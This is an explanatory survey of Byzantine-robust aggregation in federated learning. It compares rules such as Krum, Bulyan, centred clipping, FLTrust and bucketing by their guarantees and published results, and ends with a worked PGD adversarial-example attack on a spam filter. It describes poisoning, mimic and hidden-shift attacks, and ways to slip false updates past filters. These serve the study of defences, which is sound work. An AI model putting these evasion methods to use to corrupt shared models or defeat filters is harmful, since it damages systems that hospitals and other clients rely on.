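The first term is the error the attacker adds. It shrinks as N grows because clients with more examples send more similar updates, which makes false updates harder to hide. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain without any attack. No other method can achieve a better order of error under the same assumptions. The median has an additional error of order 1/N, which does not shrink when more clients join, but its guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the data.

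These formulas leave out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption, which limits only the variance of honest gradients in any direction. Both coordinate-wise rules can then have an error √d times the smallest possible error, because an attacker can cause a small error in every parameter at once. For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000.

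### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a single parameter it is the same as the ordinary median, so it also returns 1.0 for the five updates. Because the distances are not squared, a remote update has no more influence than a near one, and a minority can't move the result arbitrarily far. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) cites a proof by Chen, Su and Xu that training with this rule works as long as honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The geometric median also has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it in several steps.

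Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one of the updates it receives. With n clients, f of them Byzantine, it gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. For the five updates, f is 1 and each has two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
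| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 436.81 + 441 = 877.81 |

Krum breaks the tie by choosing the client with the lower number, so it returns 1.0 if the clients are numbered in this order.

A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two Byzantine clients working together can defeat this rule. Suppose a sixth client joins the five and sends −3.16, the average of their updates. The average of all six is then also −3.16. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the average, so the rule chooses the sixth client's update. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it computes a score.

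The original guarantee for Krum holds only while the true gradient is long compared with the random variation among honest clients. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, it must be more than six times as long as an honest client's typical deviation. Clients can reduce this deviation by computing each gradient on more examples, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Byzantine clients can still bias the server's choice of update within that region.

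Krum also wastes most of the honest clients' work, since it uses only one update per round. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it discards −20 and returns 1.05, the average of the honest updates.

Rules based on distance can miss a large error in a single parameter of a large model. Suppose that honest updates scatter independently in a million parameters, each with standard deviation σ. A false update could match the honest mean in every parameter except one, be off by 1,000σ in that one, and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to prevent this. *FedGraM* (2025) describes its two stages. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, selecting one update each time, until it has n − 2f of them. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the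 selected updates and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With 11 clients, two of them Byzantine, the server selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter.

Bulyan needs many honest clients. Baruch and colleagues give its limit as (n − 3)/4 Byzantine clients, so tolerating even one requires a federation of seven, and Bulyan can't be used on the five updates. They also argue that their hidden shift gets past Bulyan because it gets past each of the two stages separately.

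Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence called DnC (divide and conquer). When attackers all push the same way, the updates vary most in that direction. The server therefore takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction of greatest variation and removes the updates that lie farthest out along it. This can expose the hidden shift that Krum misses. If the shift is one standard deviation in each of a million parameters, the false updates lie 1,000 standard deviations from the honest average in the direction of the shift, while honest updates typically vary by one. Real gradients separate less cleanly because many parameters vary together. DnC also needs a rough estimate of the number of attackers.

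### Limiting how far one update can pull

Norm bounding keeps every client in the average but shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length. With a cap of 1.2, the attacker's −20 becomes −1.2 and the average of the five updates is 0.6, so the model still moves in the right direction, a little over half as fast as it would with honest updates alone. The cap has to be high enough for honest updates, so an attacker can always send a reversed update of that length. Late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel each other out, a few reversed updates can outweigh the remainder.

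Centred clipping measures length from a reference point instead of from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced it in 2021. The server uses its result from the previous round as the reference v and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ min(1, ρ/‖xᵢ − v‖) (xᵢ − v)

where xᵢ is what client i sends and ρ is the largest deviation allowed. With v = 1.0 and ρ = 0.2, the deviations of the five updates are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −21. The server shortens the last to −0.2, the deviations add up to zero, and the result is 1.0. No client can move the result by more than ρ/n, which is 0.04 here.

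Clients in this scheme send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, which reduces the random variation in which attackers can hide false updates. If each new gradient counts for a tenth of the average and the noise is independent from round to round, the standard deviation is about 23 per cent of that of a single gradient. Momentum also helps against small biases that add up over many rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed that the earlier robust rules cannot make training arbitrarily accurate, however long it runs.

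Neither kind of clipping changes a hidden shift of ordinary length, so these methods do about as well against it as the plain average. An attacker can also exploit the momentum. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that pushes at an angle to the honest momentum instead of straight against it. Centred clipping failed completely on all three of their datasets.

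The table compares the server's work, for n clients and d parameters, and the largest number of Byzantine clients that each rule could tolerate in a federation of ten.

| Rule | Work per round grows with | Byzantine clients among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nd | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | nd log n | 4 |
| Geometric median | nd for each step of the approximation | 4 |
| Krum | n²d | 3 in the original proof, 4 in a later one |
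| Multi-Krum | n²d | 4 |
| Bulyan | n²d | 1 |
| Norm bounding | nd | Depends on the cap |
| Centred clipping | nd | 4 at most |

The n² growth in pairs matters little in a federation of hospitals, where ten clients make 45 pairs, but 5,000 phones in a round make about 12.5 million. In tests by Yue and colleagues with 30 clients and small models, Krum took between 0.14 and 0.30 seconds.

### How far the result can be from the honest average

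A rule that does well on five chosen numbers may do badly on others. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, express the worst case as a single number, the robustness coefficient. For a rule F it is

κ* = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / V

where x̄ is the average of the n − f honest updates and V is their variance, the mean squared distance from that average. The supremum, or worst case, covers every possible set of updates and every choice of which n − f clients are honest.

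The median of the five updates is 1.0 and the honest average is 1.05, so the squared error is 0.0025. The variance of the honest updates is 0.0125, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.2. The coefficient also has to cover the case where −20 comes from an honest client with unusual data and 1.2 is the false update, because the server can't rule it out. The honest average would then be −4.25 and the variance about 82.7, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

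If a rule's coefficient κ* is finite, gradient descent with that rule is guaranteed to approach a minimum of the honest clients' loss, up to a remaining error whose limit is proportional to κ*. Multi-Krum had no such guarantee until 2026, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that runs Krum again after each selection. The proof applied only to large enough federations and only when averaging fewer than n − 2f − 2 updates, which means at most three for ten clients with two Byzantine. They left open whether a guarantee holds for the version that computes all the scores once and averages the best updates, which needs much less computation.

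Bareilles and colleagues closed this gap. They define an update's score as its mean squared distance to its n − f nearest updates, counting itself. The mean squared distance between honest updates is 2V, so honest scores average at most 2V, and so do the m lowest scores overall. An update with a low score must be fairly close to the honest average, since at least n − 2f of its n − f nearest updates are honest. This limits how far a selected false update can be from the honest average. If m is larger than f, some of the selected updates must be honest, and averaging dilutes the false ones.

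For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, Krum's coefficient lies between 1 and about 7.8. The previous upper bound, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), was 8. When Multi-Krum averages eight updates, its coefficient lies between about 1.3 and 4.4.

The lower bounds come from examples. In the one for Krum, four honest clients send 0, four send 1, and both Byzantine clients send 0. Krum picks 0 because more clients sent it. The honest average is 0.5, so the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, and their ratio is 1. In the example for Multi-Krum, six honest clients send 0, two send −1, and both Byzantine clients send 0.99. Because 0.99 is slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, Multi-Krum keeps the two false values and discards the two honest values of −1. Its result is about 0.25, whereas the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is about 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, and their ratio approaches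 4/3 as the false value approaches 1.

The two ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which rule is better in the worst case. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but Krum's true coefficient could still be lower, for example 1.2 against 4. Multi-Krum's guarantee also depends on m, the number of updates it averages. In this federation of ten, its upper bound is the same as Krum's when m is four or less, and starts to fall at five. Bareilles and colleagues also list tight bounds for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as an open problem.

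Even a good coefficient does not rule out an attack that stays within the spread of honest updates. With κ* = 4.4, the server's result could be up to about 2.1 times as far from the honest average as an honest client's update typically is. Late in training, an error of that size can point the result in the wrong direction.

### Trusted data, client histories and clusters

A server can compare clients' updates with a reference it trusts, as well as with one another. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the reference is an update the server computes on its own small, clean dataset. The server weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and its own, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all the updates to the length of its own and takes their weighted average. A reversed update gets no weight, which probably explains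 why the XFED attack, in which clients reverse their own updates, never got past this defence. A false update within the range of honest updates is harder to exclude because it can still point partly in the right direction.

In FLDetector, from 2022, the server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from the change in the global model since then. It flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This suits hospitals or data centres that take part in every round, but if a phone takes part only once, the server has no earlier update to predict from. An attacker can also send honest updates in some rounds to build up a good record.

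FLAME mainly targets backdoors and combines three measures. The server groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group, clips (shortens) any of these that are longer than the median length, and adds random noise to the combined model. The grouping is meant to remove strong backdoors, and the noise to blur the parameters that carry weak ones. Too much noise would damage the model, so clipping must first limit the strength of any surviving backdoor. Grouping can fail when hostile updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that a defence may then mistake the attackers for the honest clients and discard scattered honest updates as outliers.

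### When most clients are hostile

A rule that only compares updates with one another fails when most clients are Byzantine. If six of ten clients send false updates that could have come from honest clients with different data, the server has no reason to prefer the other four unless it has other evidence. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a small trial dataset on the server and requires only one reliably honest client.

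In each round, the server tries out every update separately. If L is the loss on the trial data and w the global model, update Δᵢ earns

θᵢ = L(w) − L(w + Δᵢ)

which is the improvement it would bring on its own. The server sets negative values to zero and divides by their total, so that the scores add up to one. It then averages each score with the client's weight from the previous round, because an honest update computed on a few examples can raise the loss by bad luck. This memory could also protect a client that turns hostile after a good start. The server therefore ignores any update that fails to lower the trial loss in the current round, whatever weight the client has earned.

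For CIFAR-10, the trial set had 500 images, compared with 50,000 for training. In a medical test, five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 heart recordings, trained a model to detect abnormal rhythms. The server's trial set had 100 recordings from a public collection that belonged to none of the hospitals.

The table shows results for detecting atrial fibrillation, measured as the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity. This is 1 for a perfect model and close to 0 for one that gives almost every recording the same answer.

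| Defence | No attack | 3 of 5 hospitals send random updates | 4 of 5 send reversed updates | 2 of 5 send a hidden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Centred clipping | 0.949 | 0.580 | 0.084 | 0.530 |

FLTrust also had trusted data, as did Zeno, an earlier defence that scores updates on it, so trusted data alone is not enough. The table makes Bant look slightly better than it is. Bant's F1 score, a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily when a condition is rare, fell from 0.830 without an attack to 0.676 with four hostile hospitals.

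The convergence proof for Bant assumes a convex loss and includes a term that grows with the ratio of all clients to honest ones. With one honest client in ten, training may therefore need about ten times as many rounds to bring that term down to the same level. A variant, AutoBant, searches for the combination of weights that gives the lowest trial loss. Its proof covers non-convex losses and doesn't include that ratio, but AutoBant did somewhat worse in the experiments because its search left small weights on hostile clients.

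In both proofs, one error term shrinks as the trial set grows and another depends on how much honest clients' data differ. If the trial data represent only some of the clients, the server may reject useful updates from the rest. The method would also be a weak defence against backdoors, since a backdoored update can lower the loss on trial data that do not contain the trigger. Molodtsov and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

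*EnCAgg* replaces trusted data with trusted clients. The server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest, which is plausible if the organiser runs some of them. The server reduces each update to the two directions in which updates vary most, groups nearby points and keeps the group around the trusted clients. An attacker could therefore make its updates look honest in those two directions and do the damage in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack with 60 per cent of clients hostile, and the model still reached 94.7 per cent accuracy.

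### Comparisons under the same attacks

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared seven aggregation rules in a simulation of 25 clients with similar data, 9 of them malicious. The table gives the final model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10 per cent. The hidden shift and Min-Max attacks stay close to the spread of honest updates, while the reversed updates are ten times the length of the honest average.

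| Rule | Hidden shift (%) | Min-Max (%) | Reversed updates (%) | PoisonedFL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.3 | 19.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | 34.8 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 17.7 | 48.0 | 57.4 |
| Bulyan | 23.7 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 58.8 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

Krum did well against the reversed updates and PoisonedFL but badly against the two attacks that imitate honest clients. Under the hidden shift, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan did worse than no defence. The comparison is unfair to Bulyan because it tolerates at most five Byzantine clients among 25.

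In Shome and Eiers's own method, CRAFT, the server compresses each update, decompresses it and measures how it has changed, for example how many values have become almost zero. The server trusts updates that change in the same way as the majority's, and takes a weighted median. Over three datasets and six attacks, CRAFT came first in 7 of 18 cases and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. Unlike DnC, it doesn't need to know the number of attackers. Shome and Eiers also tested attacks whose strength was tuned against CRAFT, but only ones that reversed updates, so an attack designed from scratch to survive compression might do better.

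Zhang and colleagues used 20 clients, and the hostile ones chose each round whether to attack or behave honestly. Their results on CIFAR-10 also show how much a defence degrades performance when no client attacks.

| Rule | No attack (%) | Hidden shift, 10% hostile (%) | Min-Max, 10% hostile (%) | Hidden shift, 60% hostile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 16.5 |
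| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 16.7 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

Without any attack, the median lowered performance by 20 percentage points and Krum by almost 9. Krum withstood the hidden shift with two hostile clients, although it failed against it in the other comparison. One likely reason is that there were fewer attackers. With 9 hostile clients among 25, the score of a false update counts its 14 nearest neighbours, and 8 of them can be identical false updates at distance zero. With 2 among 20, only one of the 16 neighbours can be. Krum may therefore be a reasonable choice against a hidden attack by very few clients, but a poor one against a larger group.

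Yue and colleagues found no defence that was best against every attack. DnC withstood several untargeted attacks on pictures of clothing but did not stop backdoors. FreqFed, which groups updates by their slowly varying components, resisted a backdoor attack and an attack that reversed updates when each was used alone, but failed when two groups of attackers used them together. They therefore had the server run several rules in every round and keep the result with the lowest loss on 100 held-out examples. Averaged over the attacks, this kept the loss of accuracy well below 10 percentage points even with 30 to 50 per cent of clients hostile. On CIFAR-10 it took 1.33 seconds per round, compared with 0.30 seconds for Krum. They then designed a new attack, Trapsetter, which steers the model towards a nearby point where it performs badly, and reported that it did 5 to 15 per cent more damage than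 earlier attacks.

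## Why differing data and few clients limit robust aggregation

Robust aggregation can go wrong even without an attacker. Suppose five hospitals train a single parameter. Three send an update of +1, and two that serve a rarer population send −1. The average is 0.2. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1, as they would without the two hospitals. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 0.33, so it gives the minority some weight.

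If the two hospitals that sent −1 were hostile, 1 would be the right answer. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell an unusual honest client from a careful attacker by comparing updates.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a model with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They used a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before, and gave the clients different digits. Averaging the clients' gradients gave 98.8 per cent accuracy. Taking the median gave 80.4 per cent, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. A model that recognises so few digits can reach that accuracy only if the test images are skewed in the same way, so it would score lower on a test set where all digits were equally common. Computing each gradient on more examples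 does not help, because clients with different digits would still produce different gradients.

An attacker can exploit this weakness with the mimic attack, in which every hostile client copies the update of one chosen honest client, so that update counts several times. A filter has little to detect, since each false update matches one from an honest client. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them hostile, and data containing equal numbers of each digit. The table gives accuracy when clients hold different digits, with and without a remedy called bucketing.

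| Rule | No attackers (%) | No attackers, bucketing (%) | Mimic attack (%) | Mimic attack, bucketing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping probably does well because it keeps every client in the average and only shortens large deviations.

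### The smallest error that any rule can guarantee

The robustness coefficient κ* is the worst-case ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance V of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* proved a lower limit for every rule that works from the updates alone. With f Byzantine clients among n,

κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f)

In the proof, n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the zeros are the honest updates, their variance V is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0 for its coefficient to be finite. But the false updates could instead be f of the zeros. The honest updates would then be n − 2f zeros and f ones, with an average of f/(n − f) and a variance of f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0, and its squared error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f).

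| Clients | Lower limit, one hostile | Lower limit, two hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule works | No rule works |
| 3 | 1 | No rule works |
| 4 | 1/2 | No rule works |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/98 | 1/48 |

If one of two clients sends 0 and the other sends 1, either could be the attacker, however similar their data are. If three clients send 0, 0 and 1, and one of them may be an attacker, the aggregation rule has to return 0 because both zeros may be honest. But if one of the zeros is false, the honest average is 0.5, and the rule has discarded one of the two honest values.

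The limit depends only on the hostile share of clients, so it is 1/3 for one attacker among five clients and also for 20 among 100. A federation of a few data centres is harder to protect because a single break-in gives the attacker a large share of the clients.

The server also rarely knows f. If a federation of five allows for two attackers instead of one, the limit rises from 1/3 to 2, even if nobody attacks. Common rules do worse than the limit. With five clients and one attacker, the coefficient is at least 1 for Krum and at least 4/3 for Multi-Krum when it averages four updates, according to formulas derived by Bareilles and colleagues.

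Additional clients help only if the aggregation rule uses them. Suppose 50 honest clients send +1, another 50 send −1, and one attacker sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. The trimmed mean, which here drops one value from each end, returns about 0.01.

Because the coefficient multiplies V, a small federation can still be safe if its members have similar data. Three data centres that shuffle their examples among themselves send nearly identical honest updates, so a rule with a coefficient of 1 makes only a small error. Three hospitals with different patients send more varied updates, so the same rule can make a larger error.

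### An error that longer training does not remove

Suppose the best value of the parameter is 1 for three of the five hospitals and −1 for the other two, and each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. Starting from 0, the hospitals send the same updates of +1 and −1 as before. Under the plain average, training settles at 0.2, where the total loss is lowest. Under the median, the parameter rises to 1 and stays there, because three hospitals then send 0 and two send −2, so the median update is 0.

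*Fixing by Mixing* gives the general form. If the variance of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds G², gradient descent with a robust rule finds a model whose squared gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*) / T

Here κ is any upper bound on the rule's coefficient, ℓ₀ is the honest clients' average loss at the start, ℓ* is the lowest possible value of that loss, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and T is the number of rounds. The second term shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the first does not depend on T. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case, where the remaining error is at least of the order of the hostile share times G², however many gradients the clients compute.

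Robust aggregation can overcome this limit if one model can fit every honest client's data at once. All honest gradients then approach zero at the same point, so false updates stand out more as training goes on. Formally, the variance of the honest gradients must be at most B² times the squared length of their average, and B² must be below a threshold that falls as the share of hostile clients grows. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks can usually fit all the data. A model with one parameter cannot if the parameter should be 1 for some hospitals and −1 for others, but a larger model might if it can use its inputs to distinguish the two populations. If hospitals give different labels to identical scans, no model can fit them all.

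### Mixing updates before aggregation

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the updates more alike before a robust rule sees them:

1. The server puts the updates in random order.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of s updates each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the robust rule to these averages.

For the five hospitals and s = 2, one possible draw is (+1, −1), (+1, −1) and (+1). The bucket averages are 0, 0 and 1, so their median is 0. The median is 1 in a fifth of all possible draws and 0 in the rest. Its long-run average is therefore 0.2, which happens to equal the honest average.

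The drawback of bucketing is that one hostile client spoils its whole bucket. Buckets of two halve the variance between honest inputs on average, but can double the hostile share. One attacker among five hospitals becomes one bad bucket among three, and two attackers can spoil two of the three. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) saw this in tests with 20 clients, reported in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. The aggregation rules tolerated at least six hostile clients without bucketing, but failed with it when more than four were hostile. The random order is another weakness, because an unlucky draw may not reduce the differences between honest inputs at all in that round.

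Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. With five hospitals and f = 1, each update becomes an average of four. A hospital that sent +1 gets 0.5, the average of three +1s and one −1. A hospital that sent −1 gets 0, the average of two +1s and two −1s. The median of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 is 0.5, which is closer to the honest average than the original median of 1.

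If a rule's coefficient is at most κ, mixing brings it to at most

8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)

With κ = 4, the formula gives about 0.4 for one attacker among 100 clients. For one attacker among five, it gives 10, which is worse than the guarantee without mixing. Mixing can improve the guarantee only if fewer than one client in nine is hostile, so a federation with one attacker needs at least ten members to benefit.

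In practice, mixing also helped against larger groups. *Fixing by Mixing* tested it on MNIST with very different data across 17 clients, four of them hostile. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without an attack, the plain average reached 98.0 per cent.

| Rule | Alone (%) | With bucketing (%) | With nearest-neighbour mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
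| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures somewhat overstate performance, since each is the highest accuracy reached at any point during training. Even so, the best combination was 19 points below training without an attack. Mixing also becomes less useful as clients' data differ more. When 30 per cent of clients were hostile, Wang and colleagues found that mixing helped most rules when the data differed moderately, but that these rules failed when the differences were extreme. If honest clients' updates are far apart, an update's nearest neighbours are more likely to include false updates.

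### When the plain average does better

A server may do better with no defence when attackers change only the labels of their training examples, a case studied in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of an organisation's spam filter, which some users try to spoil by marking spam as legitimate.

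The result has two conditions. First, poisoned clients must follow the training procedure exactly, apart from using poisoned data, which limits the harm they can do. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, one example's gradient can be at most twice as long as its vector of input features, whatever the label. A poisoned client's gradient therefore stays within some distance A of the honest average. Second, A must be at most on the order of ξ, the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. This holds, for example, when each client has examples of only one class.

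If δ is the share of poisoned clients, the plain average moves by at most δA. The error that remains after long training is then of the following order:

| Rule | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² |
| Lower limit for any method that cannot identify the poisoned clients | δ²ξ² |

With one poisoned client in ten, the expression for the trimmed mean is about 1.6 times that for the plain average, and the one for centred clipping is ten times as large. These expressions omit constant factors, so they describe how errors grow, not their exact sizes.

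Peng and colleagues tested aggregation rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate rule, although every rule did worse than training without an attack. Some loss was unavoidable because no honest client had correctly labelled examples of the poisoned client's class. When all clients had similar data, the plain average was clearly the least accurate rule for softmax regression on MNIST.

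The finding is useful where the server can trust the clients' software but not their labels. It does not protect against a client that sends a fabricated update, because A then has no limit.

In January 2026, the same group extended the result to training without a server, in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the error of a suitably weighted average depends on the share of poisoned clients in the whole network, while the error of a robust rule depends on the highest such share in any honest client's neighbourhood. If data differ strongly, the average can have the lower error in three cases: when the share in the whole network is lower than in the worst neighbourhood, when removing the poisoned clients would cut the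 honest ones off from each other, or when honest clients have few links among themselves and many poisoned neighbours.

The tests used ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. One network was a line in which the poisoned client separated the honest ones, and another was a fan in which it was linked to every other client, so it made up a third of the smallest neighbourhoods but a tenth of the network. When clients held different classes, the weighted average was the most accurate rule on both networks. On the line, a poisoned client that follows the procedure still passes on what it has learned from its honest neighbours, and a rule that rejects its model blocks this too. When clients had similar data, robust rules did better than the weighted average on the fan.

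### Two methods from 2026

Wang and colleagues designed a rule for differing data that ignores distant updates. Centred clipping only shortens such updates, so several attackers on the same side still pull the result towards them and create a lasting bias. Under the new rule, the server starts from a reference point and averages all clients' deviations from it, counting any beyond a threshold as zero. It then moves the reference point by that average and repeats. It sets the threshold from the median and the typical deviation from that median.

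They tested the rule on MNIST, sorting half of the data by digit before dividing it among 20 clients. With five hostile clients, its accuracy under the worst of six attacks was 95.0 per cent, compared with 88.1 for the median and 87.9 for the trimmed mean. With seven hostile clients, it was 91.5 per cent, and the next best rule, Krum, reached about 65. When they sorted 70 per cent of the data and made six clients hostile, the new rule reached 92.1 per cent and none of the six other rules exceeded 11.

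Most of this advantage comes from attacks with large updates. Wang and colleagues scaled up one attack, inner-product manipulation, to make its false updates longer than honest ones. Against the hidden shift with seven hostile clients, their rule scored 91.5 per cent, while a method that they prove equivalent to centred clipping scored 94.3 per cent.

The threshold can also exclude an honest minority. In the five-hospital example, three values are equal, so the typical deviation from the median is zero. If the server starts from the median, the threshold is also zero, so the rule excludes the other two values and returns 1. If the server starts from 0 and allows for one attacker, the threshold is 2, so the rule keeps all five values and returns 0.2.

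Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turn deviating updates instead of discarding them. As in FLTrust, the server computes a reference update on its own trusted data. It then gives each client's update a divergence score

λ = c(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the update and the reference and c is a setting between 0 and 1. The larger λ is, the further the server turns the update towards the reference. They tested this on handwritten characters and both CIFAR datasets, and report that it held up better than FLTrust and the geometric median when data differed greatly and many clients were hostile. A minority can still lose its influence. If c is one half and an honest client's update points directly away from the reference, λ is 1 and the reference direction replaces the client's own.

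### Who bears the cost of filtering

In the five-hospital example, the plain average gives each of the three majority hospitals a loss of 0.32 and each of the other two a loss of 0.72. Using the median instead reduces the majority's loss to 0 and raises the minority's to 2. The mean loss rises from 0.48 to 0.8, but most members are better off. A federation that chose its aggregation rule by majority vote could therefore adopt one that excludes honest members, even if it had never been attacked.

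The excluded hospitals still pay for computing and expose their updates to the server, but the model they receive may be worse for their patients than one they could have trained alone. This may not show in overall accuracy. If the rarer population makes up 2 per cent of the test cases, a model that fails on all of them loses only 2 percentage points, less than many of the differences between aggregation rules in published comparisons. A hospital can find the problem by testing the global model on its own patients, but the server cannot do so without data from that population.

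The plain average can also treat clients unfairly, because it weights them by their number of examples. A small hospital always has some influence, but only a little. In defences that rely on trusted data, whoever selects those data decides which populations count.

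## Training the shared model to withstand manipulated inputs

Even if the server rejected every false update, an attacker could still fool the finished model by altering its inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier scores the correct class by multiplying each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. An attacker changes every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers this score. People would hardly notice the change, but the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, which is almost 1. Neural networks are more complicated, but they also combine many inputs, so small coordinated changes can have a large total effect. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it only reduces the error on unaltered examples.

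### How an attacker finds the changes

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name increases the loss. The attacker starts from an input x⁽⁰⁾ with the correct label y, allows each of its numbers to change by at most ε, and repeats

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where ℓ is the loss, w the model's parameters and α the step size. Each repetition has three steps:

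1. Compute how the loss would change with each number in the input.
2. Move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any number that is now more than ε from its original value to that limit. This is the projection, Π.

Suppose a spam filter describes a message by two numbers and blocks it if the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4 is positive. A spammer's message has x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40. With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, the attack proceeds as follows:

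| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The message gets through after the second step. The third would have reached 0.38 and 0.52, but the projection stops it at the limit.

In this example the best direction never changes, so one step of length 0.10 would give the same result. Taking that single step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a neural network the best direction changes along the way, so several small steps usually do more harm than one large one.

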